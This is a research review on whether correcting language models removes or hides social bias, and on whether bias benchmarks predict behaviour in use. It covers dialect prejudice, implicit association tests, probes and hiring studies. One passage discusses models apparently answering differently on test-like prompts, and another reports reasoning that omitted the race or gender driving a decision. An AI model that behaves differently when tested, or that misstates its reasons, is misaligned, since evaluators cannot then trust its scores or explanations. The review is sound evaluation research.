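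Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. If accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, the new model may rely less on stereotypes, or it may just be better at recognising when a question has no answer.

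## Whether correcting a language model removes its bias or hides it

A low bias score after correction may mean that a language model has lost the bias, or only that the test no longer detects it. Tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 support both readings. OpenAI had trained the model with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered "unknown" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in the BBQ bias benchmark and treated groups almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions. But when the researchers asked which of two candidates should apply for which of two jobs, it tended to suggest the higher-status job for people with white-sounding names.

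A correction hides bias if the stereotype it was meant to remove still affects the model's output in situations the developer doesn't test, even if nobody intended to deceive. Hiding a stereotype differs from removing it and leaving a separate one in place, but a single low score on a bias test could result from either.

### Corrected word embeddings

An early version of the dispute concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. Software learns the vectors from large amounts of text, so words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The vectors also pick up stereotypes. One set, trained on news articles, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

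In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector points towards "he" and away from "she":

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec w \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she}).$$

Their correction subtracts that part from every word that is not gendered by definition, as "mother" is. If *g* is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$\vec w\,' = \vec w - (\vec w \cdot \vec g)\,\vec g.$$

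The corrected vector has no component along the gender direction *g*, so the bias measured along *g* is zero. Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained new embeddings that concentrate gender information in one coordinate of each word's vector, which users can remove.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, pointed out that neither method much changes how neutral words relate to each other. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.2 towards "she", and their similarity is 0.60 on a scale where 1 means identical. The correction subtracts 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, from that similarity, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 brings it to about 0.58. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is almost as close to "receptionist" as before.

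To see how much gender information remained, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that were most biased towards each gender before correction and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. The table shows how often the results matched the original bias, compared with about 50% for guessing.

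| | Gender direction subtracted | Embeddings retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, before correction | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clustering, after correction | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, before correction | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Classifier, after correction | 88.9% | 96.5% |

The corrections removed the signal that their designers measured and left most of the rest. But the experiment used only the most strongly gendered words, and some of them differ in topic as well as gender. "Breastfeeding" and "bra" were on the female list, and "teammates" and "knee surgery" were on the male one, so an algorithm could separate many of the words by topic. Gonen and Goldberg warned that résumé-screening software could learn from such patterns to favour men, but they did not test whether any did.

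### Word associations in chat models

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the vectors inside a commercial chat model, so Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), to use only the model's answers. In the original test, people sort words or pictures with two keys. In one round, white people and good things share a key, and in another, Black people and good things do. Many people are slower in the second of these rounds, even if they say they have no racial preference.

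The version for language models does not measure speed. The prompt lists words and asks the model to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. If *N*(*s*, *X*) is the number of words of type *X* that get label *s*, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1.$$

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every choice fits the stereotype. In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl" and seven "boy". Five of the "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were in science and mathematics, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In a run with "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

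In a second test, the relative decision test, the model chooses between people. It might write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The score is the share of choices that disadvantage the marginalised group, so 50% is neutral.

Bai and colleagues gave both tests to two models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four based on Meta's Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, with 33,600 prompts. On each test, the average bias was statistically significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. With so many prompts, even a tiny bias would be significant, so the size matters more. The average association score was about 0.42 standard deviations above zero and the average decision score about 0.22 above neutral, calculated by dividing the reported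 *t* statistics by the square root of the sample size. If each decision was a single choice between two options, the models disadvantaged the marginalised group about 61% of the time. They refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts but none of the word prompts.

Some of the strongest results have another possible explanation. Racial bias was greatest when the label was the word "black", which English speakers also use in unpleasant senses that have nothing to do with people. The bias was smaller when the labels were African and Arab names, and the word test found none for Asian and Hispanic names. The scores for names are therefore better evidence of bias towards people than the scores for colour words.

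GPT-4's answers were much less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time instead of giving it paired choices. Asked whether female students should study science, it said yes 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. A benchmark made up of such questions would miss most of the bias that appears in the paired choices.

### How well associations predicted decisions

To test whether the associations predicted discriminatory choices, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both tests in a single prompt. They then fitted a logistic regression relating the score on the first test to the odds of a discriminatory choice on the second. The coefficient was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.753 to 1.219, so each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds by *e*<sup>0.986</sup>, or 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made discriminatory choices half the time,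 one with a score of 1 would make them 73% of the time.

That link is substantial, but the study's design makes a link more likely. GPT-4 made the decision just after writing out its word choices, and the decision used the same names and themes. A model that had put "Ben" after "management" might assign Ben to the management workshop just to be consistent. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the close match between the tests may limit how far the result applies to real decisions.

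Two later studies used similar tests. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found biased associations in all ten models they examined, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Models with stronger associations also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 both BBQ and the word test in five languages. Of the categories tested, age showed the least bias on BBQ and the most on the word test. But they used only the first 100 BBQ items in each category, and BBQ has about 180 items per template, so their age result may depend on very few templates.

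Bai and colleagues' results do not show what correction did. Developers had already used human feedback to train all eight models in the study, which included no uncorrected versions for comparison. Human feedback might have halved the associations or left them unchanged.

### Bias triggered by dialect

One earlier study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), did compare a model with its predecessor. It tested whether models judge people by how they write when race isn't mentioned, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins with "I am".

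The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and recorded the probability of different next words. For a word *x*, the association with the dialect is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\Pr(x \mid a_i)}{\Pr(x \mid s_i)},$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is a tweet and *s<sub>i</sub>* its translation. If "lazy" were twice as likely after every tweet as after its translation, the association would be log 2, or 0.69.

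Across 12 model versions, the words most closely linked to African American English were overwhelmingly negative. For GPT-4, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked directly about African Americans, the same model gave a top five that included "intelligent", "ambitious" and "brilliant". Models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

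Hofmann and colleagues studied correction by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it had trained with human feedback. They rated the models' adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for African Americans, named directly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

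After training with human feedback, answers about a named group improved substantially, while the change in answers triggered by dialect was small enough to be chance, so the gap between them widened. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism, but the results support only the narrower claim that the training changed answers about a named group and had no clear effect on those triggered by dialect. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback.

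This counts as hiding only if the two rows measure the same bias. If one set of associations about Black people produced both kinds of answer in GPT-3, the training hid those associations. If the model had learned one set from text about African Americans and another from text that mocks their dialect, the training corrected the first and left the second unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues tested two simpler explanations, a general bias against dialects and a general bias against nonstandard English, and neither accounted for the results.

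Training may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training with human feedback, are on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English. The dialect also makes up no more than 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

Dialect bias has persisted in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models, including DeepSeek-V3, to rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably than the dialect versions. The gaps generally grew when a model rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured in standard deviations, rose by 52%. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that comparisons bring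 out bias, and it matters for hiring tools that rank candidates.

The models rated the tweets, not their writers. When they rated each tweet separately, the gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which are partly judgements of style. The gap was close to zero for determination, which is harder to infer from grammar.

Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues did not find this, but they named a group of people rather than a way of writing. Both results can be right, because developers may have trained models to speak well of African Americans without covering statements about how a tweet is written.

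Kondapally and colleagues also tried a correction aimed at dialect. They trained a Llama model to give each tweet the score it had originally given that tweet's standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the average gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. When it rated the two versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. A developer who checked only the separate ratings for the traits that improved would have concluded that the correction worked.

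### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and developers increasingly turn this on by default. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word association test with and without this reasoning. They used the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias and ran each test 50 times per model.

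| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| All four | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The OpenAI comparison uses two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. The Claude result is stronger evidence because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Llama had no such setting, so they added an instruction to think step by step. Jia and colleagues also found no significant reduction from step-by-step reasoning in their medical study.

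The effect was largest for associations between race and guilt, followed by gender and careers, and almost absent for skin tone and weight. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because words such as "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have common uses unrelated to people, whereas the stereotype about race and crime is widely known and easy to recognize.

A further test used words with no social content. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" often appears near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "peace", so an indirect test can pick up associations with both. Reasoning did not reduce these associations, so it does not seem to weaken learned associations in general. More likely, some models detect a social stereotype while reasoning and adjust their answers.

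Claude's results are the clearest sign so far that a model can score low on bias while the underlying association remains intact. Its score more than tripled when reasoning was turned off, although its trained parameters were the same. A company that always leaves reasoning on may reasonably care only about the lower score, but one that turns it off to save money would get the higher score and would not learn this from a bias report on the version with reasoning.

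### Counting the steps

Reasoning also gives researchers something new to measure. *Implicit bias-like patterns in reasoning models*, which psychologist Calvin Lai and M. H. J. Lee published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, counts reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates before its answer. Earlier checks looked only at a model's final output (Lai, 2026, *When AI Hesitates*). Lai and Lee told reasoning models how to sort words into categories, gave them a word and counted the tokens. They treated the count as a measure of effort, much as the human IAT uses response time.

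The models used more tokens for pairings that went against common stereotypes than for pairings that fitted them. Measuring tokens parallels the human test more directly than Bai and colleagues' version does, and it can detect a difference even if every final answer is correct. But such a difference is weaker evidence of harm, because a model that sorts a word correctly after 300 tokens instead of 200 has treated nobody differently. The extra tokens may still be a sign that the model would make more mistakes if it had to answer quickly.

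A higher token count can also have more than one cause. The pairing may be rare in the model's training text, or the model may be checking whether the task is offensive. Training a model to be cautious about stereotypes could make it use more tokens on the stereotyped pairings, which would shrink or reverse the measured difference without weakening the association.

### Erasing a concept inside the model

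Some researchers try to remove a concept from the model itself. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a vector called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from that vector, such as the gender of the person in a biography. A simple way to erase gender is to take the difference between the average hidden states for men and for women, scale it to length 1 to get a direction *u*, and subtract it from each hidden state *h*:

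$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

This applies the word embedding correction to whole passages and makes the two averages equal. A linear probe, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, then gives every biography the same prediction when trained on the data used to find *u*.

When one probe fails to recover gender from a model's hidden state, a different probe may still succeed. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, which are equal for men and opposite for women, and each number averages zero in both groups. There is then no difference between the groups' averages to subtract, and a linear probe fails. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, so a nonlinear probe that can multiply them would identify gender perfectly. The classifier that recovered gender from Gonen and Goldberg's corrected embeddings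 was nonlinear. A probe can also fail because it reads the wrong layer or because researchers trained it on too few examples.

Success with a probe can mislead as well. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let *T* be 1 for a surgeon and 0 for a nurse, and let *N* be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The scores

$$s_1 = T \qquad \text{and} \qquad s_2 = T + 0.4N$$

both rank every surgeon above every nurse, so they are equally accurate. But only the second changes if a female surgeon becomes a male one.

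Klein found the same thing in real probes, using two open models and biographies of surgeons and nurses. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women, close to the natural rates. For one model, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Klein then had a language model change only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each biography. Depending on the probe, this moved the "surgeon" score by 9% to 42% of the average difference between surgeons' and nurses' scores.

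Erasing gender before training the probe reduced the shift from 22% to 7% in one comparison, with no loss of accuracy. Training on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated removed most of the average shift. The erasure was linear and Klein did not test nonlinear probes, so the 7% does not measure all the gender information left in the hidden states. The experiment also measured what a probe responds to, and a model may contain information about gender that it never uses in a decision.

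### Why an association might not matter

Critics of these tests can point to a long dispute about the human version. *New study challenges the core assumption…* (Dolan, 2026) reported in September on an analysis of 109,000 IAT sessions across 39 topics, which suggests that scores depend more on people's conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice. Bai and colleagues themselves describe findings on the predictive value of implicit bias as mixed, for both people and language models.

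The new analysis affects some model tests more than others. The word association and dialect tests do not use response times, so a flaw in how psychologists interpret delays does not affect them. Lai and Lee's test is more open to this criticism, since extra tokens could also reflect an effort to avoid mistakes.

A more general objection is that a model can associate nursing with women without treating a male nurse worse. It may even need the association, because a model that had no information about stereotypes could not recognise one in a job advertisement. Bai and colleagues give this as a reason for not necessarily wanting a model with no measured bias. They recommend the word test as a first sign of where to look for bias, which is a more modest use than scoring how biased a model is.

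The objection is weaker against the decision results. Recommending Black candidates for secretarial jobs or convicting more speakers of a dialect would harm people if a company or court acted on the model's decisions. But the decisions were all hypothetical, and they don't establish whether such scores predict behaviour in realistic tasks.

Current evidence suggests that correction often changes a model's answers to direct questions about groups much more than its answers to indirect ones. There is good evidence that the original bias remains behind the corrected answers in a few cases, such as Claude's word associations with reasoning turned off, but this is unproven as a general rule. Apsel and Jones did not test whether those associations affect Claude's decisions.

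### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful experiment would test the same model before and after correction, with nothing else changed. Researchers would choose the tests in advance and keep them from the people making the correction. The tests would need to include direct questions, word associations, texts in different dialects, and decisions about people considered both one at a time and in pairs. If bias fell by a similar amount on all of them, removal would be the better explanation, but a fall only on direct questions would mean the correction was narrow.

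The samples would not have to be enormous. Detecting the 6.6-point gap in conviction rates that Hofmann and colleagues found would take about 800 independent texts per dialect, by the power formula used earlier for audits. If a correction halved the gap, detecting what remained would take about 3,200 per dialect.

Further tests could distinguish bias that is absent from bias that is only suppressed. Researchers could briefly train the corrected model on harmless, unrelated material and repeat the bias tests. If the stereotypes returned without being taught by the new material, the model must have retained them. Researchers could also erase a concept from the model's hidden states, confirm with several kinds of probe that it is hard to recover, and check whether the model's decisions change. If the decisions changed, and erasing an unrelated concept of similar size had no such effect, that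 would be evidence that the model had been using the concept.

Outside researchers can do some of this with open models. For most commercial ones, only the developer has the version from before the correction.

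## Whether bias test scores predict how a model behaves in use

Supporters and critics of bias benchmarks disagree about their predictive validity, which here means whether models with worse scores also treat people worse in practice. Supporters argue that a model that relies on stereotypes in a short test question may do the same when it writes a story or screens job applicants. Critics reply that hardly anyone asks a chatbot to guess whether a girl or a boy is bad at math, so the answer reveals little about harm.

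For years, few people who designed bias tests checked whether the scores predicted how a model behaves in use. In *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers containing 90 bias tests. They found that 68% of the tests examined only general-purpose models not yet adapted to a particular use, and they knew of no study showing a clear link between bias in those models and bias in the text that users receive. In 22% of the tests it was unclear how a good model should behave, and in 11% it was unclear what bias was being tested. One test asked models to fill the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates" and counted a preference for some countries, such as Somalia over Austria, as ethnic bias, though a model might prefer Somalia because Austria has no coast.

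### Bedtime stories, user profiles and language exercises

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared abstract tests with realistic tasks. All the tests concerned gender and 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. One of the three abstract tests measured whether a model was better at working out whom a pronoun meant when the sentence fitted a stereotype, using sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The other two gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female next words.

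For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. The researchers counted pronouns to decide whether each text was about a man or a woman. If *m<sub>o</sub>* and *f<sub>o</sub>* are the shares of texts about men and women for occupation *o*, and there are *O* occupations, two of the metrics are

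$$\text{neutrality} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o |m_o - f_o|, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_o (m_o - f_o).$$

The third, the stereotype score, is the share of texts that fit the stereotype minus the share that contradict it, averaged over occupations. Suppose a model writes 90% of plumbers as male and 90% of nurses as female. Its neutrality and stereotype scores are both 0.8, and its skew is zero. If it writes 90% of both groups as female, neutrality is still 0.8, but the skew is −0.8 and the stereotype score is zero.

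Lum and colleagues tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all from 2022 and 2023. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three abstract tests. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine realistic comparisons (three tasks with three metrics each), while a model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer who tested only bedtime stories would have learned little about bias in user profiles.

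Nine comparisons are too few to show that abstract tests are useless. If such tests picked the right model half the time, they would be right in two or fewer of nine independent comparisons about 9% of the time. The researchers also wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of taking them from users.

### Ten tests on newer models

Later work has found similar disagreement in newer models. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten bias tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Eight tests detected gender bias about occupations. In the other two, including BBQ, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

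The eight tests did not agree on which models were most biased. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's *W*, was 0.07. *W* is 1 if all the tests rank the models in the same order, and random rankings would average 0.12.

Noise could explain much of this. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, and many of them ranked the models differently when the researchers used one half of the items instead of the other. A test's reliability is the correlation expected between two equally long versions of it, and low reliability limits how well two tests can agree:

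$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}.$$

Marked Personas, which analyses descriptions of imaginary people, had a reliability of 0.39, and the pronoun test WinoBias had a reliability of 0.57. With reliabilities this low, their results would correlate at only about 0.47 even if both tests measured exactly the same thing. Several other tests had reliabilities near or below zero.

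Guey and colleagues then added six older or smaller models to make the differences between models larger. Some tests became more reliable, but their rankings still did not agree. The researchers think this is because the tests measure different things. That is plausible, although one test still had a reliability of only 0.22. They estimate that a reliability of 0.8 would take 38 items for one hiring test and about 1,000 for another test.

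The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tests measure different things. The models followed gender stereotypes when they described imaginary people, but favoured women when they had to choose between two equal job candidates. In a version of the hiring test about social class, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between candidates by gender, which may be the right response but left it without a score. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports a similar split within one model, GPT-5.4-mini, which would get opposite verdicts from a decision task and a sentence-completion task about the same groups.

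### Associations that do not reach a decision

A high score on an abstract test also does not always mean that a model will be biased in use. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. The abstract test gave a model only a surname and asked it to divide 100 points between more and less prestigious universities or types of school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave the high-status options 62 more points when the surname was elite than when it was common. Rare surnames without elite associations did not have this effect, so rarity alone does not explain the result.

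The models then scored fictional applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed. Gemini's average scores for elite and common surnames differed by 0.01 points. For five of the eight models, the results ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. For the other three, the estimates were too imprecise or too close to that limit to rule one out.

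Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study can't show that associations generally fail to predict decisions. The decisions also contained little bias to predict. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4's associations did predict its choices, but GPT-4 made those choices right after listing its associations, and with much less relevant evidence about each person.

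Questionnaires written for people may predict a model's behaviour poorly. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' scores on sexism and racism questionnaires with their behaviour in other tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and in some cases the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist way scored lowest on the questionnaire.

### How wording and format change the score

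*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 stereotype statements. Its 401 prompt templates varied the task, wording, tone, point of view and the role the model had to play, and the study collected 641,600 responses.

In a separate experiment, researchers asked each model in five equivalent ways whether it agreed with each statement. For 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once. Some of these changes would have occurred without rewording, because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice. Over three attempts, answers changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and 6.3% when it stayed the same. Rewording shifted a model's overall score by 5 to 14 percentage points but mostly did not change how the models ranked.

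The format of the task had more effect on how the models ranked. Gan and colleagues rewrote the same statements in the style of four bias tests, including BBQ. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, nine switched order at least once between formats. In five of those pairs, each model scored better than the other by a statistically clear margin in at least one format, so a buyer could have confidently concluded that either model was less biased, depending on the format used.

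Broader tests gave more stable results with the same number of responses. With 200 responses per model, the result of a test that used one template differed from the average across 360 templates by 10.6 points. When the 200 responses were drawn at random from all the templates and statements, the difference was 1.9 points. That average does not measure bias in use, because the researchers chose the templates and weighted each condition equally, regardless of how often people write such prompts. All the statements were in English.

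### Why a lower score in Hindi may not mean less bias

Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, asked whether a lower score in another language means a fairer model. He tested ten open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, using 362 English items and machine translations into seven languages. Each item has one ending that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. If *ℓ<sub>s</sub>* and *ℓ<sub>c</sub>* are the average log-probabilities per token of those endings, the score is

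$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell_s}}{e^{\ell_s} + e^{\ell_c}},$$

so 0.5 means no preference. The average score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language. It was 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi.

To see how much of the drop in other languages was noise, Kumar reworded the English items without changing their meaning. This typically moved a model's average by 0.008. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, but the drop in Spanish was not.

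A model's average score can fall even when its preferences don't weaken. Suppose 0.5 means no preference, and a model scores 0.7 and 0.6 on two items in English but 0.7 and 0.3 on their translations. The average falls from 0.65 to 0.5, although the second preference has reversed and become stronger. Kumar found signs of this pattern. Scores in other languages were generally about as far from 0.5 as in English, but items' English and translated scores were only weakly correlated (0.23, compared with 0.48 for reworded English).

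The models may reproduce different stereotypes in different languages, or the translations may have changed what the test items express. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Translated English items also cannot test for stereotypes that matter mainly in India or Kenya.

Kumar also showed that a coding mistake can easily spoil such a comparison. When he deliberately read one dataset's labels backwards and mixed up the roles of BBQ's answers, the program gave no warning, but English appeared to have an anti-stereotypical bias and none of the drops was reliable.

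### Prompts that resemble a bias test

A test could also fail to predict ordinary behaviour if models answer differently when a prompt looks like a test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied this with six open models and descriptions of people, such as someone with long hair. They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For each pair of prompts, they compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they":

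$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |P_1(g) - P_2(g)|.$$

If a model's probabilities change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the shift is 0.3. The average shift was around 0.5 for most models. Prompts that looked more like bias tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

Gao and Kreiss call this "testing mode" but do not claim that a model knows it is being tested. A simpler explanation for part of the effect is that some prompts asked for the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind and others asked for the "word", which is a different question. The study is good evidence that test-like prompts change the answers, but weak evidence that models recognise a bias test and hide their bias. An experiment on recognition would have to keep the question the same and change only details that don't affect the right answer.

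### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Tests closer to real use can find bias that simpler ones miss. Earlier studies found that telling a model not to discriminate largely removed race and gender bias from simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with four anti-bias instructions. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

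In the simple version, four open models had gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points. When details about Meta were added, one of these models, Mistral Small 24B, favoured Black candidates over white ones by 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These figures are averages over the four anti-bias instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, details and instruction. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

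Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning first, the gap with Meta's details disappeared, but it came back when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision about a résumé changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning mentioned neither.

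Karvonen and Marks also corrected the open models by editing their hidden states. They used simple made-up scenarios to find where the hidden states represent race and gender, then moved each hidden state to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, even with the realistic prompts. Simple scenarios were therefore enough to build a correction, although a simple test had not shown that the models needed one.

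This kind of experiment changes only the signal of race or gender, so it can estimate how much that signal affects a model's decision on a given prompt. It doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process, such as which jobs people apply for and what a recruiter does with the recommendation. Most of the prompts lacked a detailed job description, and the study compared only Black with white candidates and men with women.

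### Accents

Written tests cannot detect bias that depends on a speaker's voice. *VIBE* (2026) tests audio models with recordings of real people and open-ended tasks. In one collection of recordings, the average accent bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The models ranked similarly in a second collection with different accents and sentences (correlation 0.76). This agreement is much stronger than Guey and colleagues found between tests, perhaps because only the recordings changed. However, one of the collections had only 24 speakers.

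*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found that a speaker's accent can affect how helpful an answer is without making it less polite. One model, LFM2-Audio, scored 0.59 points higher on helpfulness for a Southern British accent than for an Eastern European one. In 88% of comparisons, the answers to different accents were equally respectful, so a test for rudeness alone would have missed the difference. But the result depends on the method. When an AI judge picked the best and worst answers from a set, no accent did significantly better or worse than mainstream US English.

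These experiments can estimate how an accent changes a model's answer to the same words. They do not show whether a less helpful answer led anyone to make a worse decision, or how the models handle interruptions and background noise in ordinary conversation.

### How ChatGPT responds to users' names

OpenAI researchers measured bias using real conversations in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so they took the first messages of these chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. One user had asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects varied with the name, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

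A language model compared pairs of answers and judged whether the difference between them reinforced a harmful stereotype. Since ChatGPT can give different answers to the same person, the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way:

$$\text{net rate} = \Pr(\text{fits the stereotype}) - \Pr(\text{reverses it}).$$

If the differences are random, the two terms cancel.

For gender, the rate was below 0.1% across a random sample of English requests. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly between men's and women's names. Even a rate of 0.1% would amount to 100,000 answers across 100 million requests.

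The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers. On the tasks they checked, bias was 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. This is some of the best evidence that correction can reduce bias in ordinary use, because the requests came from users rather than from a benchmark that developers might have trained the models to pass.

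But the study changed only names. If people from different groups write differently or ask for different things, replaying the same message under another name will miss any bias those differences trigger, including the dialect bias Hofmann and colleagues found. It also covered only the first answer in each chat. The language model's judgments matched those of human raters well for gender but less well for race, so the low rates for racial stereotypes are less certain. Outsiders can apply the method to other models, but they cannot check OpenAI's figures because the chats are private.

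### What fixed benchmarks are good for

Fixed benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat. X paid about $3 for the 8,256 responses in the main analysis of Chilean surnames. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes existing benchmarks as useful probes for specific kinds of bias, but criticises their prompts for being too alike and not reflecting real conversations. It proposes more realistic questions.

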